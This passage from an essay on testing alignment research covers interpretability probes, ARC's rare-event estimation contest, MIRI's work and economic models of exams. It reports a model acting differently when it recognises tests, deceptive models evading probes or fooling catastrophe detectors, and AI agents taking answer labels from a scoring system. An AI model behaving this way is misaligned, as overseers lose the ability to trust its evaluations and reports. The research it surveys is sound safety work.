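| One autoencoder feature | much worse, even on the training set | below the linear probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 features | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than the linear probe |
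| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |

The prediction failed, since the autoencoder's disadvantage was largest on the unfamiliar prompts. Part of the reason is that rebuilding the activations loses information, as the last row shows. With the score down from 0.999 to 0.951, the probe gets about one pair in 20 the wrong way round, instead of one in 1,000. The team tried training the autoencoders further on chat conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap between the sparse probes and the linear one.

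The autoencoder also helped in a way that the scores don't reflect. One of the features that best separated the two training datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers cleaned up this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. Otherwise, a linear probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts, so some of its high score was due to the autoencoder.

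Smith and colleagues could not say why the method had performed worse. The autoencoder might have missed the right concepts or learned them badly. It might also have represented misleading clues as neatly as real ones. Or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have done poorly.

### What DeepMind stopped

The team stopped fundamental research on autoencoders "for the moment" and moved to other subjects, including models trained to deceive and models that reason at length before they answer. It kept autoencoders as a tool, mainly for exploring puzzling behavior, and said it might return to the research if someone found a promising direction.

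Google DeepMind also kept making sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, it released them for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* noted that fundamental research on such tools was still a low priority. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. Although the team had moved away from the method, it released the autoencoders for other researchers to use.

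Smith and colleagues called the result of the harmful-intent test disheartening but not enough on its own to justify the change. They also relied on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried the method on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. Kantamneni's group found that adding autoencoder probes to a collection of ordinary methods gave no advantage, even when examples were scarce, labels were wrong or the test data was unfamiliar.

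Some of their early results had looked better for autoencoders, which won on 19.6 percent of the datasets when their probes could use every word of a text and the ordinary methods could use only the last. Kantamneni and Engels report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this fell to 8.7 percent when an ordinary method could also use every word. Newer autoencoders had lower reconstruction errors at the same sparsity but were hardly any better at the tasks, which is direct evidence that the error was a poor proxy for usefulness. Two members of DeepMind's team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, coauthored the study, so it was not a fully independent check. A separate group found that prompting a model worked better than turning up an autoencoder feature for getting the model to mention a chosen concept.

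DeepMind's test was an informal exam. The team hoped that autoencoders would beat the baseline, or come close while working differently, but it didn't set a pass mark or a rule for what to do if they failed. Even so, the team made a definite prediction, reported that the prediction was wrong, and changed its plans.

### Whether the exam was fair

Sam Marks, who has used autoencoders to look for hidden faults in models, thought the team had chosen a poor test. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that worked better on unfamiliar data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few concepts. A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post made a similar point about their study, that some tasks may need more features than the researchers allowed. If a perfect autoencoder would fail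 too, the test can't distinguish good methods from bad ones, which was also the problem with the midterms in the ARPA-E example.

A member of DeepMind's team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against autoencoders if they can't do it and a plain probe can. He would have accepted a score slightly below the baseline, but the size of the gap suggested that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. He also repeated that the decision rested on several failed tasks and on known defects of the method. This is a good answer for people who want to use autoencoders as detectors, but a weaker one for those who want to understand how a model works internally, because the model may represent harm a little differently from how the dataset defines it. Another reader proposed avoiding this problem by testing whether the features could predict what the model would do next,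 such as whether it would refuse.

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think they apply only to concepts that someone has already named. Someone who wants to detect dogs in a text can collect examples and train a probe, but someone who wants to know what makes people click on headlines has no list of concepts to start from, and an autoencoder can supply one. One of the two main successes they cite is this kind of search for unnamed concepts, and Movva had worked on it himself. In the other, Anthropic used closely related networks to trace how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

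DeepMind's team largely agreed about discovery, so the two sides differed mostly over how much of the field's effort it deserved. But an exam for discovery is harder to design, because no one knows in advance what there is to find. The exam also needs a baseline, to show whether simpler methods could find the same things. Kantamneni and Engels first thought that only autoencoders could reveal certain flaws in their datasets, but later found those flaws with ordinary probes, though less easily.

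Marks attributed only about 35 percent of interpretability's value to finding unexpected problems. He saw more value in correcting a model when the available data can't distinguish the cues it should use from those it shouldn't. He and his colleagues had used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's jobs from their biographies. Later work showed that deleting gendered words also worked well, and he conceded that the task had been easier than he thought.

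### Results since 2025

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of autoencoders in October 2026, and their findings mostly fit Peng's distinction. In a test of controlling which language a model answers in, a simple direction computed from the activations scored 84.5, and the same method applied to autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. The reviewers recommend trying a well-tuned probe first when the target is known, and using an autoencoder when its list of features can be used for many questions.

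They also describe a result in which, in several settings, autoencoders trained on models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real models. These scores, which researchers use to judge features, therefore cannot show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

Linear probes, meanwhile, are in use. Google has added probes to Gemini models that the public uses, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The probes need little enough compute to run all the time, but people who misuse a model are easier to detect than a model that tries to hide something. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open whether probes would still work on a model that deliberately evades them.

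### Choosing work by measurable tasks

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team turned what it had learned into general advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a neural network. It advises researchers to choose a "North Star", a stepping stone toward safe advanced AI, and then a proxy task measurable on today's models. If success on the task would not make them believe they are closer to the North Star, they need another task. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. Researchers following their curiosity should stop after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, to look for a task that confirms what they have found, though they may extend the period once.

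The team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. In the first six months it learned little about whether autoencoders could make models understandable, because nobody knew what a lower reconstruction error meant. It learned far more from the practical tasks.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model no longer misbehaved on existing tests. It behaved well because it had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers compared its activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple method.

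The example also shows that a task can't settle what a direction represents. This one might have contained some idea of misbehavior as well as the idea of being tested, so subtracting it could have caused bad behavior that would never have occurred otherwise. DeepMind's team did not believe this had happened, but the 8 percent figure cannot rule it out. Ruling it out would require understanding what the direction represented in the model.

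The team knew that a proxy task could distort research. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to thoughts like "I should lie now" would score very well on an easy benchmark but miss a careful liar. The team advised researchers to keep looking for ways in which a task might differ from the real goal. It added that some tasks test understanding fairly directly, such as when one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another has to discover it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, similarly want to judge research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field.

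Critics replied that tasks favor whatever is already useful. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's insides and then have to beat methods that skip it, so the work that survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding." Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a supporting case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing its activations. The edit worked through a route that the model did not normally use, so the researchers had controlled the model without finding out how it worked.

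A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone can plan important science this way. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps. DeepMind's team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many already did, because they enjoy it.

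In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving his personal view, defended the goal of full understanding. He compared it to using a proper debugger instead of guessing from what a program prints. He also thought that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of AI.

Gao also wants exams, but different ones. One replaces a model's activations with values predicted from a human explanation and checks whether the model still works. Another disables everything outside the circuit that supposedly explains a behavior. Every current method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and tighten them as the methods improve. A well-known explanation from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in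 total. Gao's group has explained behavior of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in small models that it trained to be simple. Nobody has shown that this would work on a leading model, and one critic replied that no person could keep all the detail of such a model in mind anyway.

Gao's tests measure understanding more directly than DeepMind's tasks do, but a researcher could do well on them for years without making any real model safer. The danger with DeepMind's tasks is that a method may help with today's models for reasons nobody understands.

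### Anthropic's aim for 2027

Anthropic became more ambitious about interpretability as DeepMind scaled back. In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's negative results, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" and wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hoped eventually to give a model a "brain scan" that would reveal lying, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other problems. Developers would scan the model, train it further to fix what they found, and scan it again.

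This implies a test like one Anthropic had already tried on a small scale. A red team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and several blue teams looked for it. More than one found it, and some of those made good use of interpretability. But Marks, who worked on a similar contest, noted that simply searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Testing interpretability itself would require comparing teams that had the tools with teams that did not.

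They would also need many faults. Suppose they plant 20 and the scan finds 14. A scan that can find only half of all faults would do at least that well about 6 percent of the time, so the result is not quite convincing evidence that the tested scan finds most faults. If the tested scan found 28 of 40, that chance would be under 1 percent. The examiners should also include healthy models, because a scan that flagged every model would find every fault. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise on their own in training.

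Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "problems", or say whether "by 2027" meant the start or end of the year. In the same essay, he more cautiously bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. That forecast could still be right if Anthropic misses its aim for 2027. But he expected AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable not to know how such systems work.

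As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published a criterion for meeting the aim or a result showing that it has been met. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is the best sign of progress, because it revealed a problem that ordinary tests had missed in a model about to be released. But the researchers already suspected what they were looking for, and the brain scan is supposed to find problems that nobody suspects. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most about 3 percent of the total. Nanda, whose team had once shared the hope of reading a model completely, told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of that hope was probably dead.

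## Theoretical alignment research at ARC and MIRI

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, wants complete explanations of neural networks. Unlike researchers who study sparse autoencoders, it does not expect people to read these explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network, and only an algorithm would have to use it. ARC's work is mostly mathematical, and it has not managed to define the kind of explanation it is looking for. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC acknowledged that it had previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress".

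ARC aims to predict how often a model will do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. Suppose developers have a detector that marks each output as catastrophic or harmless. If they could estimate the chance of a catastrophic output with little compute, they could train the model to lower it. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophic outputs, but developers learn almost nothing if they find none.

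ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the network's structure. In its simplest example, the catastrophe detector goes off only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes a few million runs in total, while waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

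The shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If one hidden cause produced all three, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than under independence. A deceptive model might have this kind of hidden connection between parts that look harmless, so a useful explanation has to reveal it.

### Sampling as the opponent

In 2025 ARC made its aim testable by asking whether its estimates could be as accurate as those from random sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling is a fair baseline because it works on any network and its error is easy to calculate. Nearly everyone also uses it, so ARC has a measurable answer to Heilmeier's question about current practice.

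Estimating the probability of a rare event by random sampling takes a very large number of samples. If an event has probability *p* and a tester tries *N* random inputs, the event will occur about *Np* times, give or take √(*Np*). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(*Np*), and reducing it to 10 percent takes 100/*p* samples. An event with a 1 percent chance requires 10,000 samples, while one with a one-in-a-billion chance requires 100 billion. A system that answers a billion questions a day would produce the one-in-a-billion event about once a day.

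For such events, though, beating sampling can be too easy. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero is extremely accurate in absolute terms. Its squared error is *p*², while sampling has an average squared error of about *p*/*N*, so guessing zero is more accurate than sampling whenever *p* is below 1/*N*. With 10,000 samples and a one-in-a-million event, the squared error of guessing zero is 100 times smaller than sampling's average, even though the guess wrongly implies that the event can never happen. A useful exam has to score relative error, or penalize underestimates in some other way.

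ARC calls its general conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that every type of network has an estimator that matches sampling for any setting of the weights, given a short explanation of the network. "Short" means no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor. ARC's first version allowed the explanation to state the answer, so ARC revised it to require that the same explanation help with many randomly chosen questions about the network.

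The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined. Roughly, it may not assume that inputs it has not checked behave like those it has. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, a crude argument puts its average output at 0, and 100 random inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep its estimate of 0 for the rest, unless it had an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. Not generalizing from the sample seems perverse for an ordinary network, but it is reasonable for one that may behave well only when someone is checking.

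Researchers can check how accurate a method is and how much computation it uses without agreeing on what "mechanistic" means. But a method could pass both checks by sampling more cleverly, and ARC is not trying to learn how to do that.

### Rare outputs in small language models

ARC had compared methods for estimating the probability of rare events before it adopted the principle. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often three small language models, with one, two and four layers, would choose a particular word or word fragment as their next output, given random text of a certain kind. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

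Two of their methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples them more often, and corrects for the oversampling. A third method, closer to ARC's idea, split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. It then combined the first part of each sample with the second part of every sample, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

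Importance sampling did best. The method closer to ARC's idea came next, and a simple baseline that fitted a bell curve barely beat a constant guess. Wu and Hilton had set aside four of the eight kinds of text until they finished developing the methods, and the methods ranked in the same order on both halves.

The "true" probabilities were also estimates, from about 4.3 billion samples. An event with a chance of one in a billion would occur about four times in that many samples, so its measured probability could easily be wrong by half. By the 100/*p* rule, the researchers would have needed over 20 times as many samples. This error probably doesn't change the ranking, which is based on thousands of cases, but it shows that even checking estimates of such small probabilities takes a very large number of samples.

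Wu and Hilton remained interested in the losing approach because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the bad output. Training against its estimates is therefore much the same as existing adversarial training. Some inputs are practically impossible to find. For example, no one can find an input that makes the cryptographic function SHA-256 give a chosen result, but treating the function as random still gives an estimate of that result's probability. This is a good reason to continue work on the approach, but it also means the experiment did not test the case ARC cared about most.

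*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later found faults in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. The splitting method tends to overestimate because, as in the example with three conditions, uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

### Networks with random weights

ARC then turned to simpler, untrained networks with random weights. By the end of 2025, it had methods that competed with sampling on several random problems, such as estimating the chance that a random point satisfies a set of random geometric constraints. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a general approach to such problems.

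The main result, from May 2026, is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The task was to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) over random inputs from a normal distribution. An MLP is a basic network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies a simple function.

Calculation can be more efficient than sampling. For example, suppose a neuron's input is a standard normal random number, and it outputs that number if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average to within 1 percent by sampling would take around 21,000 samples.

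In a deep network, the neurons' outputs affect one another and are no longer normally distributed. ARC's method tracks this with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with averages, continues with variances and covariances, and then measures how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, without ever running the network on an input.

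Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and the same accuracy, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial functions, not the neurons used in most of the experiments, and requires fairly high accuracy. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

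The method did even better on rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities as low as about one in 570,000 with a relative error of under 30 percent. Plain sampling would need over six million samples to match that accuracy, roughly 1,100 times as many. However, ARC's programs often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimized them for the hardware.

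This is strong evidence that calculation can beat sampling in at least one setting. But random networks have not learned anything, so they contain none of the structure that ARC's explanations are supposed to describe. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

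### The public contest

In May 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve on its method in a contest it ran with AIcrowd, a company that hosts research competitions. Contestants wrote programs to predict the average outputs of a network's last layer, given the network's weights and a limited computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling. The final ranking would use networks that nobody had seen.

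The first full round used 32 layers, four times as many as the warm-up, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). ARC already knew that its method got worse with depth, so it had chosen a hard test for its own approach. Variations on sampling did best, beating ARC's approach.

*Predicting a network without running*, by jamesrahenry, a contestant who placed 133rd of 311, describes how other entrants measured the gap. One team had built its own test networks, so it could replace every approximation in the standard calculation with the true value. Even with these exact values, the calculation would have placed only about fifth. The best sampling methods spread their inputs extremely evenly and skipped neurons that never fired. According to jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), another team cut the error of ARC's method by 77 percent,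 but the remaining error was still about eight times that of the best sampling design on the same networks.

For the second round, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method grows with a power of depth divided by width. The change cut that ratio from 1/8 to 1/64, which lowers the conjectured limit on the third-order version's error by a factor of 512. Plain sampling does not benefit, because the larger budget still allows about 65,000 samples of the larger network.

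So ARC changed the exam after its preferred approach had failed. It did so openly and before the second round began, and its theory had always been about wide networks. It also had good reason not to reward better sampling for another round. But if the approach wins the second round, it will still have lost the first. The two results together would show where the method works, though the networks people actually use are also trained, which adds a further complication. Submissions closed on October 17, and the organizers plan to publish a report on the final rankings and methods.

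Some contestants tried to raise their scores without solving the underlying problem, using hundreds of submissions to tune their programs to the 50 public networks, which happened to be unusually easy. One contestant found a flaw in the software that counted computation, reported it, and asked the organizers to disregard his high score. AIcrowd removed two entries whose scores were about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain.

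In addition to its score prizes, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered a prize for whichever method it thought most improved its understanding. The prize was $10,000 in the first round and $20,000 in the second, and ARC preferred mechanistic methods, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. The score prizes rewarded accuracy, which anyone could check, while ARC used its own judgment to assess the property it could not define.

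### Whether success would lead to alignment

Some readers doubt that passing ARC's tests would matter much. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of personal research notes, calls it "pretty unclear" why solving the estimation problem would be so valuable. ARC's own staff have given the most detailed reasons for doubt. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers lists what is still missing from the plan:

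- a way to find structure as training adds it to a network, and turn it into advice for the estimator
- a way to handle real inputs, such as people's questions to a chatbot, which do not follow a known formula
- a mathematical definition of good behavior to train toward
- if possible, a way to tell when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons

The first is the most urgent. ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of it, and the researcher wrote that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". There may also be no general way to recover structure from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training, which would require the developer's cooperation.

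The catastrophe detector is another weak point. A model smarter than its detector could learn to fool it, and then even a perfect estimate of how often the detector goes off would not measure how often catastrophes happen. ARC has ideas for this problem too, but beating sampling would not test them.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. He is fairly sure that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he sees a less than 50 percent chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He still considers ARC's approach the best single backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which he thinks is 20 to 30 percent likely.

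He also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a good chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. This nearly sets a date for a midterm exam, but he did not say which result would count as failure. ARC already has a suitable problem, which involves a network with one hidden layer and only its last set of weights trained. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on this problem but no solution. Solving it would be stronger evidence than another success on random weights, because the network would have learned something.

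### MIRI's abandoned research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, had worked on undefined concepts for much longer. In the 2010s its researchers argued that nobody could make a superhuman AI safe while confused about basic questions, such as how a program should reason about itself or choose between actions. They looked for definitions and theorems that would clear up the confusion.

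One of the concepts was corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues listed what they wanted from a system with an off switch. It should shut down when someone presses the switch, should not try to prevent or encourage this, and should build the same behavior into any new system it creates. They proposed making the system indifferent to whether anyone pressed the switch. But an indifferent system has no reason to make its successors obey the switch, so the proposal failed the last of these conditions.

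Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had more success in 2016 with the problem of guessing whether a mathematical statement is true before anyone has proved it. They defined good guesses as ones that no efficient betting strategy could exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk, and proved that an algorithm could meet this standard. The algorithm is far too slow to use. These papers show that theorists can set exact tests once they have written down what they want, but the tests do not establish whether the concept will matter for real AI systems.

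In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, partly to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than today's neural networks. In a 2018 update, Soares, who then ran MIRI, called the goal "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. MIRI would keep most of the results private by default, because they might help others build dangerous AI and because researchers could think more freely without having to consider publication.

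By the end of 2020, MIRI had abandoned this work as its main effort. Soares wrote that it had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether the work was done badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying idea was wrong.

MIRI had not published a midterm exam for this research, and it did not mention one when it explained why it stopped. Its leaders relied on their own judgment of how much progress they had made and how much more they could expect. "Deconfusion" would have been hard to test anyway, because people who are confused about a subject may not realize it.

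In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so MIRI would now put most of its effort into persuading governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for this halt in a 2025 book for the public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### A self-made exam and expert judgment

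ARC has a test that outsiders can run. ARC's preferred approach lost to forms of sampling in 2024 and again in 2026, but ARC continued both times, with reasons. MIRI gave up its approach without having such a test. Having a test was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a group to give up an idea. In both cases, the people who had chosen the research also decided what its results meant.

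The exam made ARC's failures more informative. Contestants could measure the maximum possible improvement to the standard calculation, and one team found a way to improve it. Outsiders could learn little from MIRI's failure, because they had not seen most of the work and Soares could not say what had gone wrong.

ARC risks publishing better estimators for years without getting any closer to one that works on trained models. Its researchers can give problems about random networks to academics in many fields and score the answers, but they have no comparable test for the work on learned structure. MIRI's leaders had only their own judgment to rely on, so they risked giving up too late or too early.

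## Whether an exam pulls research away from its aim

Any program whose exam covers only part of its aim risks, as ARC does, improving its scores without getting closer to that aim. McCarthy saw this risk in computer chess, and DeepMind's team saw it in its own work on reconstruction error. Economists have a model that explains why this happens and identifies cases in which an exam should do no harm.

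### When only one kind of work counts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Economists had usually modeled a worker with a single task, so a reward could only produce more work on that task. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks and limited attention, so a reward also changes how the worker divides that attention.

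Suppose a research team has ten units of effort to divide between two kinds of work, and the exam covers only one of them. The value of the research is the square root of the product of tested and untested effort, so neither kind is worth anything without the other.

| Tested effort | Untested effort | Exam score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
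| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Moving from 5 and 5 to 9 and 1 raises the score from 5 to 9 but lowers the value from 5 to 3. A funder who sees only the scores would think the program was going very well. The exam might also make people work harder, but at a nine-to-one split the value is only 0.3 times the total effort, so the team would need almost 17 units of effort to bring the value back to 5.

Small shifts do much less damage. A team that moved to a 6-to-4 split and also worked 10 percent harder would produce a value of about 5.4, more than it produced without the exam. The damage comes mostly from heavy pressure, such as when a team's survival depends on one number.

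Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how strongly to reward the tested work. In slightly simplified form, the best reward is

(B₁ − d × B₂) ÷ (1 + R).

Here B₁ is the value of a little more tested work, B₂ is the value of a little more untested work, and d is the amount of untested work that each extra unit of tested work displaces. R grows with the random error in the test and with the worker's dislike of risk. Suppose B₁ is 3, d is 0.5 and the test has no random error, so R is zero. If B₂ is 4, the best reward is 1, a third of what it would be if tested work displaced nothing. If B₂ is 8, the formula gives −1, and the funder should not reward test results at all. A more precise test would not help, because it would still leave out the untested work.

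In the extreme case, the untested work is essential and every hour spent on tested work is taken from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom described a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. They proved that the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed. The result depends on their assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, which is probably true of most researchers.

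d can also be negative, if doing the tested work makes the untested work easier. The reward should then be larger than B₁ alone would justify. Reddy's speech group thought nobody could judge a design choice without a complete working system, so building for the 1976 exam helped the group learn about speech. DeepMind's team likewise learned more about autoencoders from practical tasks than from studying them without a task. The objection to exams is therefore much weaker where a team has to understand the problem to pass than where passing and understanding compete for the same hours.

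The model fits research imperfectly. Its workers have no interest in the result beyond their pay, while many researchers chose their field because they care about the aim. The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cited came from sales forces and fast-food restaurants. Their model can also cover cheating, by treating it as an activity that raises the score but is worth nothing to the employer. They gave the example of a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students the answers to a statewide test. She had found a way to raise scores without teaching, rather than shifting her effort from one kind of teaching to another. The AI agents that extracted correct labels from Anthropic's scoring system had likewise found a way to raise their score without doing the work.

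### Early failure

An exam can also distort research through its timing, even if it measures the right thing. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who chooses between a familiar method and a new one in each of two periods. The familiar method has a known chance of success. The new one is less likely to work at first, but if it does, it becomes the better choice for the second period. If it fails, the worker can go back to the familiar method.

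Suppose that the familiar method works half the time. The new one has a 40 percent chance at first, which rises to 80 percent after a success. These invented numbers give the following expected successes over the two periods:

| | Familiar method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Funding continues after a failure | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| A failure in the first period ends funding | 0.75 | 0.72 |

If funding continues after a failed midterm, trying the new method is slightly better, and over three periods its lead grows to at least 0.14. If a failed midterm ends the project, the familiar method is better for the researcher. The funder may lose nothing by stopping a failed project, since it can fund someone else. But researchers who know the rule will choose the familiar method from the start, and the funder will never learn how well the new one could work.

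Manso worked out the cheapest pay scheme that would persuade someone to try the new method. It gives no bonus for success in the first period, because early success is more likely with the familiar method, but it pays well for success in both periods. A person who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is risky enough, the scheme also rewards early failure.

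This is nearly the opposite of a midterm exam that teams must pass to continue. But Manso's finding doesn't mean that funders should never stop anyone, because the threat of losing funding discourages people from doing nothing as well as from trying new methods. Which effect is stronger depends on the costs of each kind of work. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) points out that a failed project may mean that a scientist took a risk or didn't work very hard, and a funder often can't tell which. Incentives for effort therefore conflict with incentives for risk.

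Telling people that failure is acceptable may not be enough. Manso retells the story of a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches and aimed for 30 percent of its experiments to fail. Only 10 percent failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank wouldn't accept the team if it had too many failures.

### Biologists with more time

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and advised him to drop it. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he didn't have strong data in time. The project worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

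Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether more scientists would take such risks if their funders were more patient. They studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit. HHMI funded people rather than projects, usually for five years at a time, and let them change direction. At the first review, its panels cared more about whether scientists had started something new than about results. Scientists who lost their appointments got two more years of funding. By contrast, a standard NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project whose deliverables the scientist had named in advance.

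The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who worked in the same fields but depended mainly on the NIH for funding. They dropped people who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

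By this method, an HHMI appointment led to 39 percent more papers, 55 percent more papers among the most cited 5 percent in the field, and nearly twice as many among the top 1 percent. The HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. These failures count against the simplest alternative explanation, that HHMI had just picked rising stars, because rising stars should not fail more often. The HHMI scientists' research topics also changed more after their appointments.

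For about three years after the appointments, the two groups' output was similar, with the prize winners briefly ahead if anything, so a midterm exam in the second year would have shown no benefit. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, when a typical DARPA program is over or nearly over.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence against exams:

- HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its panels may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in publication records.
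- HHMI scientists had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar.
- The program combined patience with freedom, prestige and unusually good feedback, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure.
- Citations are only a proxy for creativity, and Manso was testing his own theory.

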